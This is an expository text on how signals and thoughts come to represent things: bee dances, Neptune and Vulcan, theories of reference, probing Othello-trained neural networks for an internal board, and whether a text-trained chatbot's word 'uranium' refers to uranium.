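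### Describing and directing at once

Millikan thinks the dance means both "there is food over there" and "fly over there". In a 1995 paper she called signals like this "pushmi-pullyu representations", after an animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories with a head at each end. Such a signal at once describes how things are and directs what to do about them. The recruit need not form a belief about the food, combine it with a desire for food, and infer that it should fly. Millikan regards separate beliefs and desires as a later development, useful to creatures that can apply one fact to many projects.

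The displaced bees are a good test of this. The dance gives directions that start from the hive, so a recruit that flies the danced course from the wrong starting point follows the instruction but misses the food. If recruits could do only that, description and direction would be inseparable. Wang and colleagues' bees appear to do more. If they later head for the true location from wherever they are, on a course no dancer indicated, they are using the dance's description to guide a flight other than the one it directed. By Millikan's standard, that is a step towards belief, provided the bees really have an inner map.

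### When the parties want different things

Worker bees in a colony have nearly the same interests, so a dancer has little to gain by misleading her followers. Other signallers can gain by deceiving receivers, as some North American fireflies do. A male *Photinus* flashes as he flies, and a female of his species answers. Females of the predatory genus *Photuris* imitate the answer and eat the males that come.

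Suppose that a receptive female is present in 10 per cent of the places a male passes and a predator in 2 per cent, and that both always answer. After an answering flash, the probability of a mate is 83 per cent and of a predator 17 per cent. Each probability is 8.3 times what it was before, so the flash carries as much information in favour of a predator as of a mate. Skyrms counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of a state that doesn't obtain, and as deceptive if it also benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The predator's flash is therefore deceptive. But an honest female's flash is also misleading, because it raises the probability of a predator that isn't there.

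Functional content separates the two cases. Males keep approaching such flashes because some come from mates, even though others come from predators. The flash therefore means "mate here" and is false when a predator produces it.

The arrangement survives only while deception is fairly rare. If being eaten harms a male three times as much as mating benefits him, he gains on average by approaching flashes only while fewer than a quarter of them come from predators. Above that, males do better to ignore the flashes, and without a stable response the flashes have no content. When the interests of sender and receiver are completely opposed, no code is stable, because whatever the receiver took a signal to mean, the sender would gain by sending it at the wrong time. Yet Elliott Wagner showed in 2012 that signals can carry some information even then, in populations that never reach equilibrium.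 The functional content of such signals is hard to specify because nothing keeps their use stable.

### Who divides the world into states?

To set up a signalling game, the theorist supplies a list of states, a list of acts and a table of payoffs. "East" and "west" are therefore in the model before any bee dances. One could complain, as Toribio did about Smith's regions of flux, that the model assumes the objects it was supposed to help explain.

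The complaint is partly unfair, because the payoffs help determine which situations a code distinguishes. We could split "food to the east" into "food to the east on an even-numbered day" and "food to the east on an odd-numbered day", but recruits would have no reason to act differently in the two cases, so a code that separated them would work no better. The differences a stable code marks depend on what the receivers can do and what they need. Bees that search by smell at the end of a flight, for example, hardly need to distinguish locations a few metres apart when the food is two kilometres away.

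But we can't use payoffs to choose between descriptions that always apply together, so adding a second animal doesn't settle the dispute about what the frog's signal means.

The game also assumes that the sender's behaviour can vary with the state. This need not be circular, because something can be affected by a state without representing it, and the sender can be as simple as a cell that responds to light. But the bee, like the ant, gets a position estimate from path integration. She has this estimate before she dances, so if it is a representation, the dance did not make it one. Some philosophers apply the model within a single animal, treating the eyes as senders and the muscles as receivers, or memory as a message from an animal to its later self. Much then depends on whether one animal really contains a separate sender and receiver. Shea's doubt about this led him to do without separate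 consumers in the case of the ant.

Coordination between sender and receiver best explains how a signal with no natural connection to a place can be right or wrong about it. Such coordination requires creatures that already have needs and some sensitivity to their surroundings. A recruit can then set out for a meadow she has never visited, because another bee has been there.

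## Neptune, Vulcan and events outside the light cone: things that never acted on the thinker

In September 1846 the astronomer Johann Galle received directions to Neptune from Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated the planet's position in Paris from the motion of Uranus. Unlike a dancing bee, which has been to the place it signals, Le Verrier had never seen the planet.

### Two planets worked out on paper

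By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravitation. Le Verrier supposed an unknown planet was pulling on it and worked out where that planet had to be. His letter reached Galle in Berlin on 23 September. That night Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune in under an hour, less than one degree from the predicted place.

Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions. Its point nearest the sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a belt of small bodies, lay inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then wrote to him about a black dot he had seen crossing the sun. Le Verrier went to question him, came away satisfied, and in January 1860 announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan. He calculated its year as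 19 days and 17 hours. Astronomers searched for it during eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the extra shift as an effect of the sun's mass curving spacetime, so Vulcan was no longer needed to account for it.

Le Verrier reasoned in much the same way about Neptune and Vulcan, and thinking about one presumably felt no different from thinking about the other. But only "Neptune" named something, so the difference must lie at least partly outside his head.

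Causation alone doesn't explain why "Neptune" referred to something and "Vulcan" didn't. Neptune acted on Le Verrier indirectly. It pulled on Uranus, light from Uranus reached telescopes, observers recorded its positions, and he read their tables. But the curved spacetime around the sun also acted on him indirectly, through Mercury's motion and the tables of its positions. If a name referred to whatever caused the puzzling data, "Vulcan" would name the curvature of spacetime.

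### Descriptions and chains of speakers

The obvious explanation is that Le Verrier had a description in mind each time. Neptune fitted "the planet that is disturbing Uranus", but nothing fitted "the planet that is disturbing Mercury from inside its orbit". Description theories, which go back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, explain names in general this way. "Aristotle" might mean "the last great philosopher of antiquity" and refer to whoever fits that description. In a later version, the name refers to whoever fits most of a cluster of descriptions. A thing can fit a description without any contact with the thinker, so these theories have no special difficulty with distant or future things.

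Saul Kripke attacked description theories of names in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something", which fits thousands of others, but they can still use his name to talk about him. People also refer successfully when their descriptions fit someone else. Suppose all someone believes about Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he actually stole the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt. On a description theory, she has been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks she has clearly been talking about Gödel and has a false belief about him. He also gives an example he believed to be real. People credit Giuseppe Peano with axioms that Richard Dedekind discovered first, but "Peano" doesn't refer to Dedekind.

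A description theorist might change the description to "the man whom most people credit with the proof". But people can credit Gödel with something only if they can already refer to him. If everyone relied on this description, no one would have said whom they were crediting.

In Kripke's alternative picture, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on. A stranger at the far end of the chain can refer to him without knowing much about him or remembering where she heard the name. Her reference depends on the actual chain, not on her beliefs about it. If she picked up "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, but thinks she heard it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, she still refers to the orator.

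According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *historical causal theories* entry, the person who introduces a name can fix its reference either by perceiving the thing or by describing it. Kripke uses Neptune as an example of the second method. Describing Neptune as the planet that disturbs Uranus fixes what the name refers to but does not give the name's meaning. If something had knocked Neptune off course a million years ago, it would not have disturbed Uranus, but it would still have been Neptune.

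The mistakes that can stop a name from referring depend on whether the name was introduced by pointing at something or by describing it. Galileo saw Neptune in December 1612 and January 1613 and took it for a star. If he had named it then, the name would have referred to Neptune despite his error, because he was looking at the thing he named. Le Verrier relied on a description, so the part that identified the planet had to be true. He badly overestimated Neptune's distance from the sun, but this didn't matter because he was right that a planet was disturbing Uranus. His mistake about Vulcan was in the identifying part of the description.

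Kripke did not claim to have a complete theory. A chain leads from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but he thinks the children are probably not talking about the saint. So a name needs something more than a chain to keep referring to its original bearer.

### Twin Earth, gold and an ant

Hilary Putnam argued that words for kinds of stuff also depend on contact for their reference. In a 1975 essay he imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a compound other than H₂O. In 1750 no one on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have described what they called "water" in the same words and had the same sensations when they drank it. (The example ignores the fact that human bodies are mostly water.) Putnam held that the word nevertheless referred to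 H₂O when the man on Earth used it and to XYZ when his double did, because each used it for the same stuff as the liquid around him.

The Twin Earth argument also applies to Neptune. A Le Verrier on Twin Earth would have written "the planet that is disturbing Uranus" and referred to a different planet, because his word "Uranus" named a different planet too. Le Verrier's own description referred to Neptune only because "Uranus" already named a planet that astronomers had seen.

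Putnam identified another source of reference, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Most people can't reliably tell gold from other yellow metals, but they can talk about gold because they are willing to defer to those who can. This deference depends on living experts, whereas Kripke's chain runs back to the event that introduced a name. Deferring to experts would not have helped anyone distinguish H₂O from XYZ in 1750, because no expert could tell them apart.

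Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say the ant hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and didn't intend to depict anyone. Putnam concludes that resemblance alone is not enough for representation, and argues that the same holds for words. He requires an appropriate causal connection between a term and the object it refers to, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls a "causal constraint".

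It is hard to say which kind of causal link is appropriate. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that someone's use of "gold" has causal links with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with the metal. According to Müller, Putnam later argued that the explanation has to include the speaker's desire to refer to that metal by that word. Kripke's chain seems to need a similar intention, to use the name as other speakers do. Such desires and intentions are already about something, which is one reason philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can join the chain. The causal-historical theory therefore explains how reference spreads through a community much better than it explains how anything came to refer in the first place.

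The causal theory of reference also has trouble with names that have no bearer. The chain for "Vulcan" leads back to astronomers who proposed a planet, and the chain for "Sherlock Holmes" to a novelist who was only pretending to name someone. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, these two both contribute nothing, yet "Vulcan is hot" and "Holmes is hot" plainly differ in meaning. Kripke also denies that any possible person would have been Holmes, and *Kripke Was Right Even If He Was Wrong* reports that he takes the same view of Vulcan. On this view, even a planet inside Mercury's orbit would not have been Vulcan. That is hard to accept, since Le Verrier would surely have said that astronomers had found the planet he was looking for. A description theory gives the more natural answer that such a planet would have been Vulcan.

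### A flare no one here can have seen

Most defenders of causal theories hold that basic representations get their content through contact or selection, and that rules of combination then produce content for things no one has encountered. "Planet", "inside", "orbit" and "Mercury" all have suitable causal histories, and together they describe Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist. Fodor's critics treated UNICORN the same way, as a compound of simpler symbols.

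Neptune had at least pulled on Uranus. To remove even that link, consider the phrase "the first flare on Proxima Centauri after noon today". The star is about 4.25 light-years away and flares often. Someone who uses the phrase at noon cannot have received any signal from the flare, and won't for more than four years. Nor can anything she does now affect it. The phrase can still pick out exactly one event:

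1. "Proxima Centauri" is the name of a star that astronomers identified by its light. The light was more than four years old, but it came from that star.
2. "Flare" applies to a kind of outburst that people have observed on the sun and on other stars.
3. "After noon today" depends on a nearby clock and on the relation *later than*, which people learn from ordinary sequences such as lightning and thunder.
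4. "The first" tells us how to choose. Of all the events that fit the rest of the phrase, it selects the earliest.

None of these steps requires the flare to affect the thinker. The words and the rule set a condition, and events on the star determine which flare, if any, meets it. If the star had stopped flaring for good last year, the phrase would refer to nothing, just like "Vulcan", and no one on Earth could know that yet.

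"Noon" is ambiguous over such a distance. According to relativity, two people passing each other at the speed of an airliner can disagree by nearly two minutes about which moment at the star is simultaneous with noon here. To make the word exact, the speaker has to choose a standard, such as clocks at rest relative to the sun, which she can do without any contact with the flare.

A causal theorist might answer that the speaker and the flare are still indirectly connected, because the star's earlier activity both sent light to Earth and led to the coming flare. This shared cause explains why she is right to expect a flare. But it also leads to a great many other flares, and only the structure of the phrase singles out this one.

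Future people have not acted on the thinker either. The philosopher David Kaplan proposed the name "Newman 1" for the first child born in the twenty-second century. Nobody can meet the child when introducing the name, so a description alone has to fix whom it refers to. Some philosophers doubt that a description is enough for a thought about that particular child, rather than a thought that someone or other will be born first. Keith Donnellan raised the same doubt about what Le Verrier could know of Neptune before anyone had observed it. The distinction matters less for truth than for knowledge. For example, if someone guesses that the next flare on Proxima Centauri will be large, the size of that flare makes her guess true or false.

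### What the rules rest on

The strategy depends on rules for combining representations, and these rules need content too. No one has been in contact with *not*, *all* or *the first*. One proposal is that such words get their meaning from the inferences people make with them. For example, people follow the rules for "or" and "not" when they conclude "it is in the shed" from "it is in the house or the shed" and "it is not in the house". Another proposal is that evolution or learning favoured the ways of combining representations that led to successful action.

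Both proposals face a problem that Kripke, in a later book, drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the same results when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The problem is to say what makes it true that she meant addition. One could likewise invent a word "first\*", which picks out the earliest event if its light has had time to arrive and the latest one otherwise. If all her past uses of "first" concerned events whose light had already arrived, they would fit both "first" and "first\*", but the two words would pick out different flares when light from the earliest flare had not yet had time to arrive.

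A reasonable reply is that a brain that followed the strange rule would need an extra part to check whether light has arrived. A mechanism that compares two times and keeps the earlier one has no such part. This favours the ordinary rule but doesn't settle the matter, because real mechanisms make mistakes and wear out, and we have to decide which of their responses count as following the rule before we can say what the rule is.

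Numbers pose a different difficulty. The phrase "the smallest prime number above a million" referred to 1,000,003 even before anyone worked that out. Combination explains this well, provided that we can already refer to smaller numbers and to operations such as division. But numbers don't reflect light or exert gravity. A child learns "three" from contact with three goats or three spoons, not from contact with the number itself.

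Perhaps number words don't name objects. "There are three goats" could mean that there is a goat, and another, and another, and no more. This works for counting but is harder to extend to "there are infinitely many primes". Others say that numbers are fictions, like Sherlock Holmes, though then it is odd that engineers rely on them. A third option is to accept that people can refer to numbers without a causal connection, so that Putnam's constraint applies only to some terms. None of these views is generally accepted, and the combination strategy doesn't help to choose between them, because it assumes that the basic terms already have content.

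### Truths that make no difference

Millikan's theory looks well suited to absent things, because a rule that maps signals onto the world covers cases that have never come up. A bee's dance for food 2,317 metres away has a definite content even if no bee has ever danced for that distance. Similarly, replacing one name with another in a sentence changes what the sentence is about in a regular way. In reply to Hutto and Myin, Mann and Pain stress that such mappings depend on function and are not natural covariations. A signal can therefore map onto something with which it has never covaried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan has pointed out that tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow.

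In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke asks whether functions can determine such a rule beyond the cases that affect us. Suppose a forager believes that all mushrooms of a certain kind are poisonous, and that this belief keeps her alive. Her success requires only that the mushrooms she might eat be poisonous, not those that grew and rotted on an island no one ever visited. If a belief's content is whatever must be true for it to serve its function, she seems to believe only that all the mushrooms *that could affect her* are poisonous. But her belief is stronger than that, because one harmless mushroom on the island would make it false.

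On the standard picture of an expanding universe, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than about 17 billion light-years away. People can wonder whether a star is exploding in such a galaxy now, and there is presumably a fact about it, but no creature on Earth has ever done better or worse because of a fact like that.

Millikan could reply that the simplest explanation of the forager's success uses the general rule, and that "which could make a difference to her" adds nothing to the explanation. But Peacocke argues that the forager can succeed even if the general claim is false. Millikan could also appeal to combination, as Papineau does for beliefs. "All" would get its content from cases such as "all the eggs in this nest", and people would then apply it to mushrooms and galaxies. But everything in the nest can make a difference to the person who looks,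 so we can't tell from these cases whether "all" has a hidden restriction.

The restriction fits less well with other things people say. Someone can think that there are mushrooms that will never make any difference to her. This thought is sensible and almost certainly true, but it would contradict itself if her words covered only things that could make a difference to her. This suggests that the inferences people make with "all" and "some" help fix their content. Teleosemantics can allow for this, but then success in action no longer fixes content by itself.

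### What reaching is for

Smith thinks the point of having representations is to deal with what is not acting on the creature now. Getting past causal limits is "what semantics is for", so he thinks philosophers would be wrong to treat reference to absent things as a strange exception. He adds that a creature can sometimes use correlations between what is at its surface and what is further away, often through a great deal of inference. Le Verrier, for example, inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. He used similar reasoning about Mercury's orbit to predict Vulcan, a planet that does not exist.

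This gives a reason for creatures to have such a capacity, but doesn't explain how it works. Smith says that the question of how people refer "has by no means been answered", and complains that existing theories take objects for granted. The terms "Proxima Centauri" and "flare" both depend on someone having already divided the world into stars and outbursts.

Preparing for later contact does not explain every case. Thinking about what is behind a rock is useful because the creature may soon go there, much as the sunflower meets the sun again when it comes out from behind the tree. But people can also think about an exploding star in a galaxy whose light will never reach them. They can probably do so because the words and rules they developed for nearer things have no built-in limit of distance, and not because thinking about such a star was ever useful.

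## A network trained on Othello moves: does it represent the board?

Researchers can find an internal state in a small artificial neural network, alter it, and see how the network's output changes. Nobody can do this with the state in Le Verrier's brain that was about Vulcan, to see where he would have told astronomers to look instead. If researchers train the network on a board game, they also know the true position after every move, so they can compare the network's internal states with it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations*.

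### What the network receives

Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour several times in a game.

The network receives only a list of moves. Each move is a code for one of 60 squares, since the four in the centre start full. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5, that discs have colours, or whose turn it is. The network outputs a probability for every possible next move, and training repeatedly adjusts its connections to raise the probability of the move that actually came next.

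Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that the network had not just memorised games, they trained another on data without one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The second network's top choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

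### Reading the board from inside

A probe is a small separate program that is trained to predict some fact from a network's internal activity, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results. Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the 27 per cent for an untrained network. A more complex, nonlinear probe misclassified only 1.7 per cent, compared with roughly 25 per cent for an untrained network.

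Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. A disc that stays black therefore switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. To recover its colour, the earlier linear probes would have had to reverse their output on alternate moves, which a weighted sum can't do. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent.

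Even a very accurate probe doesn't establish that the network represents the board, partly because much of the board can be guessed from the list of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calculated how accurately one can guess the board from who placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. When squares are labelled black, white or empty, this method gets 80 per cent right, which is better than the linear probe. When they are labelled "mine", "yours" or "empty", it gets 81 per cent, compared with the probe's 99 per cent, so the network's activity does reflect the changes of colour.

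A complex probe may also do some of the computation itself, working out the board from activity that contains only the moves. This is much less of a concern with a linear probe. But no probe can show that the network uses the information.

### Changing the board from inside

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a creature that calls out legal moves in someone's Othello game. The creature turns out to have a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of play. The natural conclusion is that it uses the seeds to choose its calls. One could test this by swapping a seed for one of the other kind and listening to the next call.

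Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, altered its activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and let the computation continue. The network's predictions shifted toward the legal moves on the altered board, as they should if it uses this activity as its record of the board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activity.

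To score a result, both teams took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They counted as errors any illegal moves in this set and any legal moves missing from it.

| Change to one square | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play can reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
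| Flip a disc, giving a board that legal play cannot reach (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results show that the activity guides the predictions in the way a record of the board would. That record is spread over more than one layer. When Li and colleagues changed a disc at one layer, the next layer partly restored it, so they had to repeat the change at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likens the activity to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from a single layer but may need to change several layers to control it.

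### A coherent model or a bundle of shortcuts?

The network doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Near the end most squares are full, and simpler cues may be enough. Yet altering the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both that representation and simpler cues.

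Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report work that describes the network as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) draws on other studies to describe a two-step process in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. The two descriptions are partly compatible, since a network could use many untidy local rules to keep that representation accurate.

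In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether such networks rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, retrained networks on a few examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different lists of moves leading to the same board. An Othello-trained network of the same general type as Li and colleagues' did no better than one that had never seen the game. They also retrained networks to output the whole board. When a network's board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They concluded that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

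In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then retrained it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

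Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues supplied ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not snowball. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. For a short time step Δ*t*,

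next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)².

A network that receives only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, which depends on gravity. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Probes found almost exactly this difference. They recovered the force from the two-position network with a fit of 0.999, where 1 is perfect, and from the hundred-position network with a fit of about 0.9. The shape of the ellipse was easier to read from the hundred-position network, which also predicted better. So a network can predict well without the force law and still have a coherent model, in this case Kepler's ellipses. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not test whether the networks use these quantities.

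In 2024 a team that included Vafa trained another network on random taxi routes through Manhattan. It gave legal turns 99 per cent of the time, but it seemed clearly incoherent because the street map implied by its routes was full of impossible streets. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the network's internal activity and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of intersections from the activity with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they changed the activity so that it represented the taxi as next to its destination, the network's next move usually completed the trip from there for at least one test route.

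The network's errors came mainly from losing track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long trips far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection can weaken until a wrong one replaces it. So the bad routes were poor evidence that the network had no map. Vafa and colleagues' Othello tests call for the same caution. They are good evidence that networks don't readily apply their representation of the board to new tasks, but they don't negate the evidence that a network uses it for the original task.

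How much a network's training leaves it to work out also affects what it learns. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained networks on artificial worlds with general rules, such as one action undoing another. Networks trained one step at a time failed to apply this rule to steps left out of training. Those trained on two actions in a row, without being given the state in between, applied it with at least 93 per cent accuracy. Othello is closer to the second case, because the network never receives the boards between moves. But neither kind of training taught networks that repeating an action a certain number of times returns the world to its starting state.

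### The board, or only the moves?

The moves completely determine the board, so a state that carries information about the board also carries information about the moves. By the data-processing inequality, it can't carry more information about the board than the moves do. Someone could therefore argue that the network's states are only about sequences of moves, and that the board is our way of describing them.

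Correlation can't settle whether the network represents the board, but altering the network's internal state to match a board that legal play cannot reach can help. The altered state can't stand for a sequence of legal moves, because no such sequence leads to that board. Yet the network's predictions fit the impossible board with an average of only 0.06 errors. The best explanation is that later layers use the state as a record of what is on each square.

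The board that the network represents can be the abstract position, meaning the arrangement of discs that the moves produce. The program that generated the random games kept track of this position, and no wooden board is needed. The content of the network's states still isn't perfectly precise. The state for C4 might mean "my disc is here" or "this square can hold one end of a trapped line". In Othello these are always true together, so the choice between them resembles the dispute about the frog.

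### Selection, use and error

According to teleosemantics, whether these states represent the board depends on whether training selected them *because* they tracked it. In random games, the best prediction depends only on which next moves are legal, which in turn depends on the board and whose turn it is. Connections that helped track the board would therefore have reduced the network's errors, and training would have strengthened them. The "mine" and "yours" code also fits this explanation, because the legality of a move depends on which discs belong to the player making it. Networks trained on Sudoku show a similar fit between code and rules. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), parts of them attend to whole rows, columns or boxes and lower the probability of digits already there.

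But training rewarded the network for predicting moves correctly, not for representing the board accurately. Two boards with the same legal moves required the same prediction, so training gave the network less reason to distinguish them. The case that training selected for representing a disc is strongest when the disc affects which moves are legal. It is weaker for other discs, although tracking them may help the network predict later moves.

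The interventions also satisfy much of Shea's requirement that a system use the correspondence between its states and the world. Changing one disc altered the legal moves along the lines through that square, so the network's processing depends on how squares are related. Millière and Buckner count this as a minimal "world model". They add that there is no evidence that the network simulates possible futures on its inner board, which would be closer to what Pfeiffer and Foster's rats appear to do before setting off.

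If tracking the board is the state's function, the network misrepresents C4 when its state for that square is "mine" but the moves so far have put an opponent's disc there. By this standard, Li and colleagues' altered states are false, even though the network's next moves fit them. To find errors that arise without intervention, we can adapt a test that Millière and Buckner describe for grammar. When the network makes an illegal move, we first check whether the probe reads the wrong disc on a relevant square, and whether the move would have been legal with that disc there. Then we correct the network's state for that square only. If the illegal move disappears, the mistaken state probably caused it. The first step alone is not enough, because the probe may have misread the state.

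Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with the taxi network. In about a quarter of its illegal moves on one test, the strongest pattern was the one for a wrong intersection. Removing that pattern eliminated about 55 per cent of the probability that the network gave to illegal moves. As with the desert ant, we can partly explain the system's error by identifying the location its state represented.

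### Where no rulebook ties text to facts

An Othello transcript can't be false about its own game. Each legal list of moves produces exactly one position, so tracking the position is very useful for predicting the moves. Ordinary text, however, includes lies, fiction, guesses and outdated news, and a sentence can remain common after it stops being true.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard. A network trained only to predict text would still do well by completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", because most people would write that. Othello has no equivalent, because a disc changes colour only as the result of a move on the list.

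A match between a language model's states and the world may therefore be a side effect of their match with patterns in text. Williams suggests testing this by adjusting the states to fit either the facts or the word patterns more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two differ, as they might for Australia's capital if "Australia" appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". It also requires knowing the facts, which is easy for capitals but much harder for most of what people write about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text may be enough for representation in rule-bound domains like board games, but their main argument about chatbots relies on the training that comes afterwards.

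## A chatbot's word "uranium": reference through text

A chatbot asked for the half-life of uranium-238 will usually give the right answer, about 4.5 billion years. The chatbot runs on a language model, a network that learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a huge body of text, much as the Othello network learned to predict moves. Many models now process images too, but the hardest case is a model that has received only text. It has had no contact with uranium or with any instrument that detects it. What people write about uranium can also be false, unlike a list of Othello moves.

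We can ask whether any state inside the model represents uranium and whether the word "uranium" in its answer refers to uranium, and the two answers may differ. When a machine in a railway station plays "the train to Leeds is delayed", it produces an English sentence about Leeds, although nothing inside the machine represents Leeds. Conversely, a desert ant arguably represents its nest but produces no sentences.

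### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching symbols and passes back good answers, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand Chinese either. Critics replied that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rulebook and room, and Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière set this "Chinese room" aside because it concerns understanding, which Searle leaves unexplained. A frog's signal may represent something even if the frog understands nothing, so the Chinese room doesn't settle whether a model's states represent anything.

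Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) is closer to that question. Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could have original intentionality. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. He proposed connecting some symbols to things through the senses and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "striped horse".

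Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller also thought the octopus couldn't connect the word "coconut" with coconuts, because it had never come across the two together.

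Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions like the one about the bear, so the octopus is a poor guide to what a system can do after learning from text. The point about coconuts doesn't depend on performance, since a system might give excellent answers using only patterns among words. But as Williams observes, the example is strongest if causal or informational relations are the only way to get content about the world. It also assumes that such a relation doesn't count if it runs through other people's words.

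### From uranium to text to a state in the model

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that assumption in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which they published in February 2026 after it had circulated in earlier versions for almost three years. The title refers to vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model computes with instead of Harnad's symbols. People use "grounding" for several things, including links between words and sensory states, links among words, and agreement between speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is essential to the problem. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

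1. A state is about something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain, and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information.
2. People write about uranium because they have mined it, measured it or learned about it from others. Text therefore carries information about uranium, and a model trained on text can have states that carry some of it too.
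3. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through fine-tuning, which is further training that rewards answers for being helpful, harmless and accurate.
4. Whether an answer about uranium is accurate depends on uranium. Fine-tuning for accuracy therefore favours some states because they carry information about it.
5. Such states meet both conditions, so they are about uranium, and so are the sentences they help to produce. The model needs no body or camera.

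The second step relies on a comparison with people. Hardly anyone has handled enriched uranium, but people can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in the chain that passes such information along. On this view, people are part of the history that produced the model's states, but what those states represent doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, and that independence is what matters for original intentionality.

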